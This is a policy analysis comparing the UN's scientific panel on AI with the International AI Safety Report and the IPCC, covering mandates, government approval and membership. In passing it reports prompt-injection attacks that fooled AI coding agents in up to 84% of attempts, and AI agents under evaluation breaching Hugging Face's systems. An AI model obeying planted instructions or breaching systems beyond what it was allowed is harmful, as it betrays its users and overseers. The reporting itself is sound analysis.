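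On the economy, the panel mostly reports how widely forecasts differ. Cautious estimates put AI's contribution to productivity at under 1% over ten years, while others project that output will be 5% to 7% higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel attributes part of this spread to how quickly firms adopt AI and reorganise their work around it. Factories had electricity for decades before it clearly made them more productive, because they first had to redesign their buildings and routines. Weak effects today therefore don't show whether later effects will be large or small. The panel considers the central unresolved question to be who will receive the gains.

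The report's fourth domain is security, systems and environmental implications. Attackers who hid instructions in documents and code fooled widely used AI coding agents in up to 84% of attempts. Advanced models also helped Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, find security flaws. It fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The same capability would help criminals if they found the flaws first. The panel reports that AI is using more energy and water, but that standard measurements across an AI system's life are lacking.

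On human rights, information and democracy, the panel cites research in which further training made a language model up to 51% more persuasive. Between 15% and 40% of such models' claims were probably misinformation, yet people found false claims as persuasive as true ones. The panel is less careful about elections. It refers at one point to documented cases of deepfakes that "heavily influenced" elections, but acknowledges in a longer discussion that experts disagree over whether recent cases involved AI interference. The longer discussion is more cautious and the better one to rely on.

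On culture, autonomy and child safety, the panel describes AI systems that work much better in English than in most of the world's 7,000 languages. One machine translation into Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An estimated 1.2 million children in eleven countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. The panel also found that AI companions can reduce loneliness in the short term but can encourage dependence and sometimes respond harmfully to people in crisis.

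The last domain is management, governance and reliability. The panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes of ethics, and found that they rarely include any measurement of whether they work. It argues that evaluators should test AI as people use it, with its tools and surroundings, because a model that behaves well on its own may behave differently once it can run software. The panel also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. This comes close to a policy recommendation, and it favours the organisation that created the panel, so it deserves less weight than the findings.

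The panel covers all this in 58 pages, including references. The 2026 International AI Safety Report has a narrower subject but is about four times as long. Many of the panel's findings are single bullet points with a citation. Officials can use them to learn which problems exist and where to read more, but will seldom find enough detail to judge how strong the evidence is.

### What the panel could not establish

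The United Nations panel lists seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up across a whole economy
- how AI will change employment
- how far AI helps people outside governments to misuse chemistry and biology
- how much AI harms the environment and uses up resources
- what effects its supply chain has, from mining to the disposal of hardware
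- whether governance instruments work
- how AI's effects on individuals add up to effects on culture, civic life and society

The gap on governance is probably the most awkward for governments, because they have dozens of instruments to choose from and the panel cannot tell them which ones reduce harm. One of the panel's planned briefs covers this, but the panel can only summarise other people's evaluations, and it describes the existing evidence as thin.

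The last gap also weakens one of the report's claims. In the executive summary, the panel writes that AI-generated persuasion is contributing to a gradual erosion of information integrity, which can weaken the "shared reality" that democracy needs. Yet the panel also lists the path from individual conversations with AI to this kind of social effect as something researchers understand poorly. Experiments have shown that chatbots can change people's minds, but not that whole societies are losing the ability to agree on facts, and the summary should have distinguished between the two.

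### Whose views the report represents

The report is not an official UN position, though readers could easily take it for one because the UN's name is on the cover and the UN owns the copyright. The disclaimer says that the panel alone is responsible for the content, and that the report does not represent the views of the UN, any government, or any organisation that employs a panel member. According to the UN's FAQ, the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

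The disclaimer also limits what readers can attribute to the members. The report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably they meant "unanimous"). Readers therefore cannot claim that all forty experts, including the two Americans and the two Chinese, believe a particular sentence. They can say at most that each member had the chance to object publicly to the report and chose not to. That is still worth knowing because the members come from so many countries, but it is weak evidence about any single finding.

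### What the military exclusion removes

The resolution's exclusion of military AI became stricter as governments negotiated. In an early draft of the UN General Assembly resolution, from June 2025, the opening paragraph mentioned the "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact. The draft considered from 24 June stated that the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. By 17 July, the draft also limited the activities of the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, and the final text kept that wording. If the resolution had only said that it focused on non-military AI, the panel could have argued that it was free to discuss a military use where the evidence led there.

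The limit appears in the preamble, which normally gives background in a UN resolution, rather than among the numbered decisions. The panel still treats it as binding. Russia told the co-chairs in June that their work should cover only non-military uses, and India called for strict adherence to the mandate.

The panel does not assess lethal autonomous weapons, or how armed forces might use AI to choose targets or plan operations. It also leaves out the misuse of chemical and biological technologies "to the extent that they concern military domain". It can therefore consider whether AI would help a terrorist or a lone amateur make a biological weapon, but not whether AI would help a government's weapons programme.

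This line is hard to draw because it depends on who is using a model and why, while the model contains the same information in both cases. A test that showed a model guiding users through producing a dangerous virus would matter to people worried about either kind of user. The panel could report the test but could not discuss what a state might do with the model. That is a serious omission, since states have the laboratories, staff and money to use such help. Even on the part it may cover, the panel concludes only that AI is lowering the expertise someone needs and that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood.

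It is similarly hard to decide which cyberattacks fall within the panel's mandate. According to UN Transcripts, Bengio told the Assembly that the panel had left out questions that were really about military applications, but that AI's hacking abilities are within its mandate because they also concern criminals and terrorists. An attack on a power station by a group working for a government may count as either military or criminal. The International AI Safety Report has no rule excluding military applications, and its 2026 edition discusses the use of AI by hackers with links to states. A government that wants to know about threats from other governments will therefore get less help from the UN panel than from the Safety Report, even though the panel covers more subjects.

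### Later briefs, the 2027 report and the review

With its preliminary report, the panel announced plans for briefs on the environment, child safety and governance instruments, and possibly on AI in space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. The first brief it published instead assessed how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 21 September 2026).

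How the panel will work in future is less clear. Bengio said in June that it might set up a way to consult experts and other interested parties, but gave no details. At the same meeting, the UK asked whether the panel would publish its methodology, and how members and non-members had divided the drafting. According to UN Transcripts, Ressa replied that drafting was collective and that any member could challenge the wording, but neither co-chair said whether the panel would publish its methodology. It should do so with its next report, if not before, since its members will no longer have to invent their procedures in a hurry, as they did in 2026.

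The next report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. In its launch announcement, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called this its "first comprehensive report". The panel has promised to take the results of the Geneva Dialogue into account and said it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Such requests could make the report more useful to governments, but they could also crowd out subjects that no government wants to raise, unless the panel keeps the right to refuse them.

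The UN General Assembly decided that it "may" consider whether to continue the terms of reference of the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The resolution does not require a decision and sets no expiry date. This suggests that both bodies will continue unless the Assembly ends them, although it would have to appoint or reappoint panel members before February 2029.

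If the review takes place in late 2027, as the UN plans, governments will have only one full annual report by which to judge the panel. The panel's members will write that report knowing that governments may decide a few months later whether the panel survives, which gives the members a reason to avoid findings that would anger a large group of states. A review after two or three full reports would have put less pressure on the first and given governments more evidence.

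## Should governments approve the text?

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report both leave the final wording to experts. In the climate and biodiversity assessments that served as their models, governments approve the summary before publication. Supporters of government approval argue that it is harder for a government to reject a finding it has already accepted. Opponents expect approval to cause delays and weaken the text. The IPCC's history offers evidence for both views.

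### How the IPCC produces a report

The IPCC's members are 195 governments, which meet about twice a year and decide which reports to commission. In each cycle, three working groups of scientists write one main report each, on the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and mitigation (cutting emissions). A shorter synthesis report then combines the three.

Each main report goes through the same steps:

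1. **Scoping.** Experts propose an outline, and governments agree on it at a plenary session. They settled the outlines for the current cycle in 2025 in Hangzhou, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after most difficult meeting in China*, an article from a climate news site.
2. **Choosing authors.** Governments and organisations nominate experts. The IPCC's Bureau, a committee of scientists whom the governments elect, picks the authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, genders and disciplines.
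3. **Drafting and review.** Outside experts comment on a first draft. Governments join them in commenting on the second, and later comment again on the draft summary.
4. **Approval.** Delegates meet the lead authors, usually for about a week, and go through the summary for policymakers line by line.

The IPCC's procedures, as revised in Kampala (IPCC, 2011), distinguish approval from acceptance. Governments approve the summary by agreeing on each line. They accept the chapters behind it as balanced and comprehensive without negotiating the wording. Governments can therefore rewrite only a few dozen pages of a report that may run to thousands, but those pages matter most. In Aberystwyth University's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* (2024), a scholar who has studied the IPCC for 15 years calls the summary "the only bit most people read".

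Delegates are supposed to seek consensus, and the rules let a government that still disagrees put its view on record. In practice, delegates usually keep negotiating until nobody objects, so one determined government can often get a sentence changed or removed. The authors can resist a change that contradicts their chapters, but they can't force delegates to keep a sentence.

### From line-by-line approval to no approval

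IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, gives governments similar powers. They decide an assessment's objectives, scope and outline, and they approve its summary at the end. Pouget and colleagues write that this approval is typically less detailed than the IPCC's. IPBES's formal rules also provide for line-by-line discussion, so the difference is mainly in practice. IPBES also sets up working groups as it needs them, while the IPCC keeps the same three.

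| | IPCC | IPBES | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Governments, on experts' advice | Governments, on experts' advice | The chair, after hearing governments' nominees | The panel, within the General Assembly's mandate |
| Who writes | Nominated experts whom the Bureau selects | Experts in temporary groups | Writers whom the chair appoints | The panel's forty members |
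| Who can block a sentence | In practice, any government, in the summary only | In practice, any government, in the summary only | The chair | No single member, though members can state their dissent |
| How long it takes | Five to seven years | About three years | About a year | Four months for the preliminary report, then yearly |

Government involvement doesn't explain all of the difference in speed. Going by the dates in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the current IPCC dispute, the first IPCC cycle took 21 months and the sixth took almost seven and a half years, although governments took part in both. The scientific literature grew enormously in between, and the pandemic disrupted the sixth cycle. A government-approved AI report might therefore take much less than five years, but producing one every year would be hard.

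### What governments gain from approving a text

Approval makes it harder for a government to dispute a finding later, such as in treaty negotiations, because its own delegate has agreed that the finding is accurate. Bill Hare, who runs the research institute Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that IPCC reports helped in the first global stocktake, a review of climate progress that countries carry out every five years under the Paris Agreement. IPCC authors attended the discussions and pushed back when countries' arguments conflicted with the evidence. Hare said this helped establish that national pledges fell far short of the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

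Governments can still distance themselves from what they have approved. In October 2018 they approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at a UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would agree only to note it. Approval makes a finding politically harder to disown, but a government that cares enough will still disown it.

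Officials also learn by negotiating. A delegate who wants to change a sentence first has to understand it, and the authors are there to explain it. Pouget and colleagues consider this valuable in itself, because the same officials later take part in other international talks and in policymaking at home. This is plausible, but they do not measure how much officials learn.

The delegations that would benefit most from government approval may also be the least able to stay until the end. The IPCC's 2025 session in Hangzhou ran more than 30 hours over, and Carbon Brief reports that many small delegations, especially from small islands and the least developed countries, had to leave before the final decisions. That session dealt with plans rather than the text of a summary, but approval sessions overrun too. A procedure that is supposed to give every country a say can therefore favour countries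 that can afford to keep their delegates there longer.

Line-by-line reading can also catch mistakes. If nearly 200 delegations had gone through the executive summary of the UN panel's preliminary report with the authors, somebody would probably have questioned its claim about self-driving laboratories. But governments don't need a veto to catch mistakes, because a round of written comments before publication would be enough.

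### What approval removes

The IPCC's 2014 summary on mitigation is the best-known case of governments cutting material that the authors wanted to keep. The material analysed how emissions differed between groups of countries and why. This was sensitive because governments were about to negotiate the Paris Agreement, and emerging economies did not want a chart to suggest that they should do more. Carbon Brief's *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*, which draws on articles by some of those involved, reports that delegates couldn't agree, ran short of time and removed the material altogether.

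Governments cut even more from the part of the summary on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on that subject, complained afterwards that they had removed almost three-quarters of the text, in some places because of objections from only one or two delegations.

These accounts come from people who lost the argument, and delegates might say that the deleted charts grouped countries in a misleading way. Even so, the accounts show how approval can weaken a summary through omission. The analysis remained in the chapters and nobody inserted a false statement, but the summary said less about the subject on which governments disagreed most, which was probably where an impartial description would have been most useful. Pouget and colleagues note a more serious accusation, that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions in pursuit of political compromise.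 The 2014 deletions don't support that charge, because leaving out who emits what does not make climate change look milder.

Experts also weaken a text when they have to agree among themselves, as Ressa acknowledged of the UN panel. But a scientist on the panel is supposed to object because the evidence is weak, whereas a government delegate may object to a well-supported finding because it is inconvenient.

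Some findings about AI would predictably be inconvenient for governments, such as those on state-linked hackers or the dominance of American and Chinese developers. If governments had to approve the reports, the states concerned could demand changes to the sentences about them. They might also defend their companies, much as oil-producing states defend their main industry at the IPCC. A summary approved this way would have real political weight, but it might contain little about cyberattacks, market power or the failures of particular developers.

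### The dispute over the IPCC's timetable

Governments at the IPCC also control the schedule. In earlier cycles, they took between seven months and almost two years to agree on publication dates. The current cycle began in July 2023, and by early December 2026, more than three years later, they had still not agreed.

The disagreement has lasted almost three years and is mainly about the second global stocktake, which ends in November 2028. Many countries want all three main reports before then, so that negotiators can use them. Others, including China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want more time, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*. By October, delegates had narrowed the choice to four schedules (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). The first report would appear in April or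 May 2028 under all of them. The last would appear in September or October 2028 under two of the schedules and in February or July 2029 under the other two, a difference of at most ten months.

Some of the reasons for delay are good. Researchers in poorer countries take longer to get their work published, and a later deadline would let the reports include more of it. Patricia Nying'uro, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, has said that the faster schedule leaves developing countries too little time to do research, publish it and contribute properly. Their governments also have fewer people to review drafts, and under the faster schedule the reviews of different reports would overlap. But developing countries are divided on this. Hare told Carbon Brief that most countries, including small island states and the least developed countries, support the faster schedule.

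Some governments may have less respectable motives for delay. Kari De Pryck, who studies climate politics at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", because some countries would benefit if the reports came late, although she also considered some of the concerns about inclusion legitimate. Matti Goldberg, a former official of the UN climate secretariat, expects that reports published in time for the stocktake would put countries under much more pressure to be ambitious. The drawback of a procedure that binds governments is that those that fear such pressure have a reason to delay the reports, and the IPCC's rules allow them to do so.

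The harm so far has been limited, because the authors have kept drafting while governments approve one year's work at a time. That will become harder in 2027, when the competing schedules start to require meetings on different dates. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed on a budget for 2027 in early December but again postponed the decision on the timetable.

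This dispute is better evidence against letting governments control the calendar than against letting them approve a text. Governments can have one power without the other. The General Assembly avoided the problem at the UN panel by requiring a yearly report in the founding resolution, so nobody can reopen the question at each meeting. Still, approval makes any timetable more contentious, because governments have to find the staff and time for it. Even in the IPCC's fastest case, governments took seven months to agree on publication dates, longer than the UN panel took to write its preliminary report.

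### The 2025 fight over the UN panel

When governments negotiated the UN panel's rules in 2025, they argued about a much weaker role for governments than the one they have in the IPCC. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel administrative and governance guidance and to have more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries, he writes, "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

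Oweke was a party to the dispute, but other evidence fits his account. France told the General Assembly in June 2026 that it had worked to secure the panel's independence when governments drew up the mandate, according to UN Transcripts. The drafts also show that a link to governments was added and then removed within three weeks.

Costa Rica and Spain, which led the talks, did not initially propose a body of states. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), from 28 February, described a panel of independent experts, with open nominations and a selection committee. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a note by a civil-society project that followed the talks, the two countries' first full draft, on 19 March, split the panel in two. The Secretary-General would appoint twenty experts to choose the research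 topics and oversee everything the panel published. The General Assembly would elect forty advisers to contribute to the work, so governments would elect most of the people involved but not the experts in charge.

The draft of 15 May came closest to what the developing countries wanted. It included a Plenary on AI, a standing body under the General Assembly, which would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). A twenty-person committee would appoint the panel's members. The Plenary would elect half of the committee, and the Secretary-General would choose the other half. Governments still could not have approved or amended a report, but experts who hoped for a second term would have found it hard to ignore the Plenary's advice, because it helped to decide who was reappointed.

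By 4 June, the draft resolution no longer included the Plenary or the appointment committee. The Secretary-General would instead give the General Assembly a closed list of forty names to appoint, and the panel would meet governments once a year to hear their views. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that this version also explicitly required the panel's report to be non-prescriptive. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), published two weeks later by the human rights group Global Partners Digital, credited the May draft with important improvements but raised serious concerns about whether the new bodies would be transparent and effective.

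Governments won back a little influence over the summer. In late June, the negotiators raised the number of meetings with the General Assembly to as many as two a year and removed the word "closed" from the description of the list. In July, they dropped a promise to give due consideration to governments' nominees. The final resolution restored that promise, but only for those nominees, whereas the June drafts had also mentioned "other nominations".

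The developing countries therefore lost the standing body but kept a regular hearing and some influence over appointments. In one respect, governments gained more power than the May draft would have given them, because the General Assembly appoints the members whom the Secretary-General recommends. The outcome also ruled out, at least for now, the proposal by Pouget and colleagues for a state-approved UN report alongside a separate independent one.

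Richer countries had good reason to oppose the Plenary in the form proposed in May, because it would have both advised the panel and had power over its membership. But they could have separated the two roles. A meeting of governments that discussed only which questions the panel should study would have threatened the panel's independence much less. It would also have addressed the reasonable worry, among countries that buy AI systems but do not build them, that experts from elsewhere will decide what is worth studying.

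A year later, the positions were less clear-cut. UN Transcripts shows that India, a member of the developing countries' bloc, warned in June 2026 against turning the panel into a forum for political negotiation. Pakistan praised the panel's design for keeping it independent of both governments and companies. The Philippines asked for regular interaction between the panel and member states, which the existing resolution already allows.

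### A panel without a plenary or rules of procedure

The IPCC and IPBES each have a plenary of member states that sets the organisation's rules, including those for preparing reports, making decisions and handling conflicts of interest. The UN panel has no such body, and its founding resolution does not specify who should write the rules. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text out of political expediency.

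The panel has therefore had to make its own rules, such as the procedure for signing off its report. This helped it work fast, because a plenary would first have had to adopt rules and elect officers, and could hardly have finished in time for a report in July. But because the panel made these rules itself, it can also change them, and the members appointed in 2029 will not have to keep them.

The most worrying gap is in how the panel handles conflicts of interest. The UN General Assembly requires members to disclose conflicts but does not say who should judge them, or whether a member with a serious conflict must stay out of a discussion. In June, the EU asked the co-chairs what the panel does in practice. According to UN Transcripts, Ressa replied that it has continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can see its documents or attend its meetings, and that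 members raise any concern about undue influence among themselves. These are sensible precautions, but governments have to trust the panel's account of them. The panel should at least publish its rules, including what happens after a member discloses a conflict.

It is also unclear who would investigate if the panel made a serious error. After an outcry over mistakes in the IPCC's 2007 assessment, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair commissioned an independent review of its procedures, which the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, carried out in 2010. The IPCC's member governments then revised the rules. These changes came more than twenty years after the IPCC was founded, so a plenary doesn't guarantee good rules, but it does have the authority to fix them. Only the General Assembly has that authority over the UN panel's rules, and it would have to pass a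 new resolution or wait for the review of the Global Digital Compact.

Without a plenary, governments also have no way to agree on what they want from the panel. In June, the EU alone suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs. China hoped for practical and actionable recommendations, while Switzerland said that drafting political recommendations was not the panel's role. The co-chairs could settle that disagreement by citing the word "non-prescriptive" in the resolution, but the resolution does not help them choose among dozens of requested topics. They are free to pick the most important ones, but a government that dislikes their choice can say that nobody consulted it. IPCC authors can answer that complaint by saying that governments agreed to the outline.

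The first meeting with the General Assembly took place twelve days before the panel published its report, too late for governments to influence what the report covered. The panel could ask the Assembly to hold one of the two yearly meetings before the panel settles a report's outline, and then publish governments' requests with its reasons for accepting or declining them. This would give governments much of the influence over scope that they have at IPBES, without letting them negotiate the findings, and it would not require a new resolution. The next report is due in May 2027, so there is little time left to do this for that edition.

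## Which countries take part, and what follows when one refuses?

A government can refuse to support either series of AI reports, but it cannot veto any of their text. In February 2026 the United States withheld support from both. It was not on the list of countries backing the second International AI Safety Report, and on 12 February it voted against appointing the UN panel's members.

A country can take part in these reports in three ways. Its government can back the process by voting for it or nominating an expert. Its experts can write or review the text, with or without their government's approval. Its government can also use the findings, even if it did not help produce them, because both series are free to read.

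Journalists and governments often confuse a country's support for the process with the presence of its experts. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) describes two Americans on the UN panel as United States "representatives", but both professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve in their personal capacity. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) treats the two Chinese members as a sign of China's engagement in UN governance. In June, Poland told the General Assembly that it was proud to have a citizen on the panel (UN Transcripts).

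### The vote of February 2026

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without a vote, since no country, including the United States, insisted on one. At the same meeting, according to the UN's summary, the United States called for a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. So it chose to let the AI resolution pass, though not necessarily because it approved. A month earlier, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had opposed letting international bodies create AI governance frameworks, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

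Less than six months later, when the Assembly appointed the members, the United States did ask for a recorded vote. According to the UN, 117 countries voted in favour, two voted against (the United States and Paraguay), and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*.

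The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle new technologies. This is a weak objection to the panel, which is not allowed to recommend regulation. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what comes next, because some of the panel's supporters hope that shared evidence will lead to shared rules. At the same meeting, Spain said that AI demands "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself".

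Lovelace also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The panel has no authority over AI, and only four of its forty members come from China, Russia or Iran. But the concern about influence has some basis. Ukraine supported the panel and abstained only because of its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, who, according to the Ukrainian delegate, has a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine could not vote against him alone, because the Assembly had to accept or reject the whole list.

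The Associated Press reports a third objection, that the UN did not choose the members transparently. This is the fairest of the three. Several UN bodies reviewed the candidates, but the UN does not appear to have explained why it chose some over others. Even so, voting against all forty was a blunt response. The UK, which had its own concerns about transparency, urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing disagreements.

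The United States has since opposed global governance of AI in principle but been more flexible in practice. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation to the India AI Impact Summit, as saying on 20 February that the country "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents this position as a defence of national sovereignty. In June, a State Department official saw value in coordinating with other countries on "real-world harms". The transcript of that month's General Assembly briefing records no American statement. However, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a White House adviser spoke about AI adoption and economic growth at the Global Dialogue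 in Geneva in July.

### Who nominated experts for the Safety Report?

Nominating someone to the Expert Advisory Panel commits a government to much less, because the report states that it does not necessarily represent the views of its supporting governments. The 2025 edition lists an American nominee, Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. Bengio's team finished that edition in December 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, so Khan's nomination reflects the Biden administration's policy.

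The 2026 list of countries is the same as the 2025 list without the United States. Bengio has confirmed that the US government commented on earlier versions of the 2026 report but declined to put its name to the final one. It is unclear whether the government formally nominated anyone. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a journalist's question about the decision, and no official seems to have explained it publicly. It seems more likely that the government was applying its general policy on international bodies than that it disliked something in the text, since it gave similar reasons for its other refusals that winter.

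China has stayed in both series. It nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences for the 2025 edition and is also on the 2026 list. Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers for both editions.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the UN panel's members | Against | In favour |
| Members of the UN panel | 2 | 2 |
| On the Expert Advisory Panel, 2025 edition | Yes | Yes |
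| On the Expert Advisory Panel, 2026 edition | No | Yes |
| Companies reviewing the 2026 edition | Several, including OpenAI and Anthropic | None |
| Notable AI models produced in 2025 | 59 | 35 |
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers | 75% | 15% |

Companies did not follow their governments in taking part or staying out. OpenAI joined the reviewers just as the US government dropped out, while Chinese developers were absent even though China's government stayed. The absence of Chinese developers may well have harmed the 2026 edition more than the absence of an American nominee, since developers know their own models better than any government adviser does.

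China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Participants in an anonymous discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said the signatories included no Western countries and few African ones. The United States has a rival group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Other countries do not see these groups as alternatives to the UN. Costa Rica, which helped lead the negotiations that created the UN panel, and El Salvador, which co-chaired the first Global Dialogue, both joined Pax Silica in June.

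### Counting the seats

The table below sorts the UN panel's members by nationality and the Expert Advisory Panel's 29 countries by the UN's regional groups. The Western group also includes Australia, Canada, Israel, New Zealand and Türkiye, and the table counts the United States there too.

| UN regional group | Share of UN member states | UN panel members | Countries on the 2026 Expert Advisory Panel |
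|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 28% | 8 (20%) | 3 (10%) |
| Asia-Pacific | 28% | 10 (25%) | 9 (31%) |
| Eastern Europe | 12% | 3 (8%) | 1 (3%) |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 17% | 4 (10%) | 3 (10%) |
| Western Europe and others | 15% | 15 (38%) | 13 (45%) |

The UN panel is more balanced than the Expert Advisory Panel, but on both, the Western group's share of members is more than twice its share of UN member states. Africa has the largest shortfall on the Expert Advisory Panel, where Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are the only African countries with nominees.

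Counting by level of development gives a similar result. The developing countries in the Group of 77 and China make up 69% of the UN's members, but their nationals hold only 19 of the 40 seats on the UN panel (48%), and the bloc accounts for 12 of the 29 countries on the Expert Advisory Panel (41%). These figures overstate poorer countries' representation, because the bloc includes rich countries such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Of the countries the UN lists as least developed, meaning the poorest and most vulnerable, four (Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Senegal and Uganda) have a national on the UN panel, but only Rwanda is on the Expert Advisory Panel.

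The Expert Advisory Panel has this make-up largely because of who was invited to the Bletchley summit in 2023. According to a July 2025 list of Bengio's expert advisers, they come from the thirty nations invited to the summit, as well as the UN, the EU and the OECD. No country has joined since. Whoever runs a third edition could easily invite more countries, and Egypt, Ethiopia, Pakistan and South Africa would be reasonable first choices, since each has an expert on the UN panel.

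Seats on the UN panel are distributed very differently from AI development. The United States and China each have two of the forty seats. If the UN had allocated seats by the number of notable models each country produced in 2025, Americans would have about 22 and Chinese experts about 13. If it had allocated them by computing power, using the estimates the panel cites, the figures would be 30 and 6. Nobody proposed such a formula, and it would be a poor one for a body that is supposed to assess AI's effects on everyone.

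Nationality is an imperfect measure of members' experience. The UN counts Hoda Heidari as Iranian, but she worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh when she helped write the 2025 Safety Report. The panel may therefore have more direct knowledge of American AI research, and less experience of daily life in developing countries, than its two American and 19 developing-country seats suggest.

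### What do developing countries gain from a seat?

Developing countries mostly ask for a say in which questions the experts study and for help building their own capacity. When the Assembly created the panel, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said that the bloc had been flexible in the negotiations but had not given up on either request. Uganda told the co-chairs in June 2026 that countries like it lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems.

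There is some evidence that a broader membership changes what gets studied. Before the Geneva Dialogue, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most governments are in developing countries, so a report that responds to governments will probably give more space to access, training and infrastructure than one designed by researchers alone. Maria Ressa, one of the panel's co-chairs, said that members from the Global South had argued strongly for examining AI's opportunities. The preliminary report contains much more about languages, farming and health care in poorer countries than the 2026 Safety Report, but we can't attribute all of that to the members, because the panel's mandate also required it to cover opportunities.

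Giving a country a seat on the panel does not fill gaps in the research about that country. Indonesia pointed out in June that AI research from developing countries remains limited, and Morocco said that data are missing for whole countries. An expert from Senegal could tell the panel that nobody has studied how AI affects Senegalese workers, but the panel couldn't do the study. Indonesia suggested that the panel involve more researchers from the Global South and use more regional case studies, which would at least help it find work that English-language journals overlook.

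Developing countries also have different interests. China, which the bloc's name includes, produced a third of the notable models in 2025, while most other members depend on foreign systems. A Chinese expert and a Ugandan expert may agree on the need for open models but disagree about how much to trust the companies that release them, and counting both as voices of the Global South hides that disagreement.

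### Can a report have force without the United States?

The argument that these reports need the United States is that American companies build most of the leading models, and the US government has more power over them than any other government. After the United States left, the 29 countries on the Expert Advisory Panel had at most a quarter of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, based on the UN panel's figures. Even if they all accepted the whole report, most of the developers it describes would still be subject to a government that had declined to support it. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues agreed that American engagement would improve any international forum's chances of progress. They also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much on AI unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems.

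The US government may also know things that the reports' writers do not. In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. An American nominee who knew about those models could be a very useful reviewer, but part of the process is classified, so the nominee might not be able to say much.

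Most governments need these reports for decisions that don't depend on American consent. A health ministry deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system, or a police force preparing for AI-assisted fraud, needs reliable information whether or not the United States has endorsed it. The 29 countries on the Expert Advisory Panel contain more than half of the world's people, and more than 170 countries attended the Geneva Dialogue, according to the EU diplomatic service's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). A common account of the evidence also means governments don't have to choose between an American and a Chinese one.

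Each argument holds for a different group of readers. American support matters a great deal if the aim is to change how companies build and release models, and much less if the aim is to help other governments prepare for the results. Even with that support, neither report could have bound the US government. The United States had a nominee for the 2025 edition, but a new administration still changed course within weeks.

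The findings can also influence American law without federal backing. Participants in the same discussion said that the reporting rules in California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, draw partly on the International AI Safety Report, and that the report's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks appears in Chinese AI law. These are second-hand accounts from an anonymous meeting, but they suggest that a government's vote doesn't reliably predict whether anyone in its country will use a report.

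### The comparison with climate bodies

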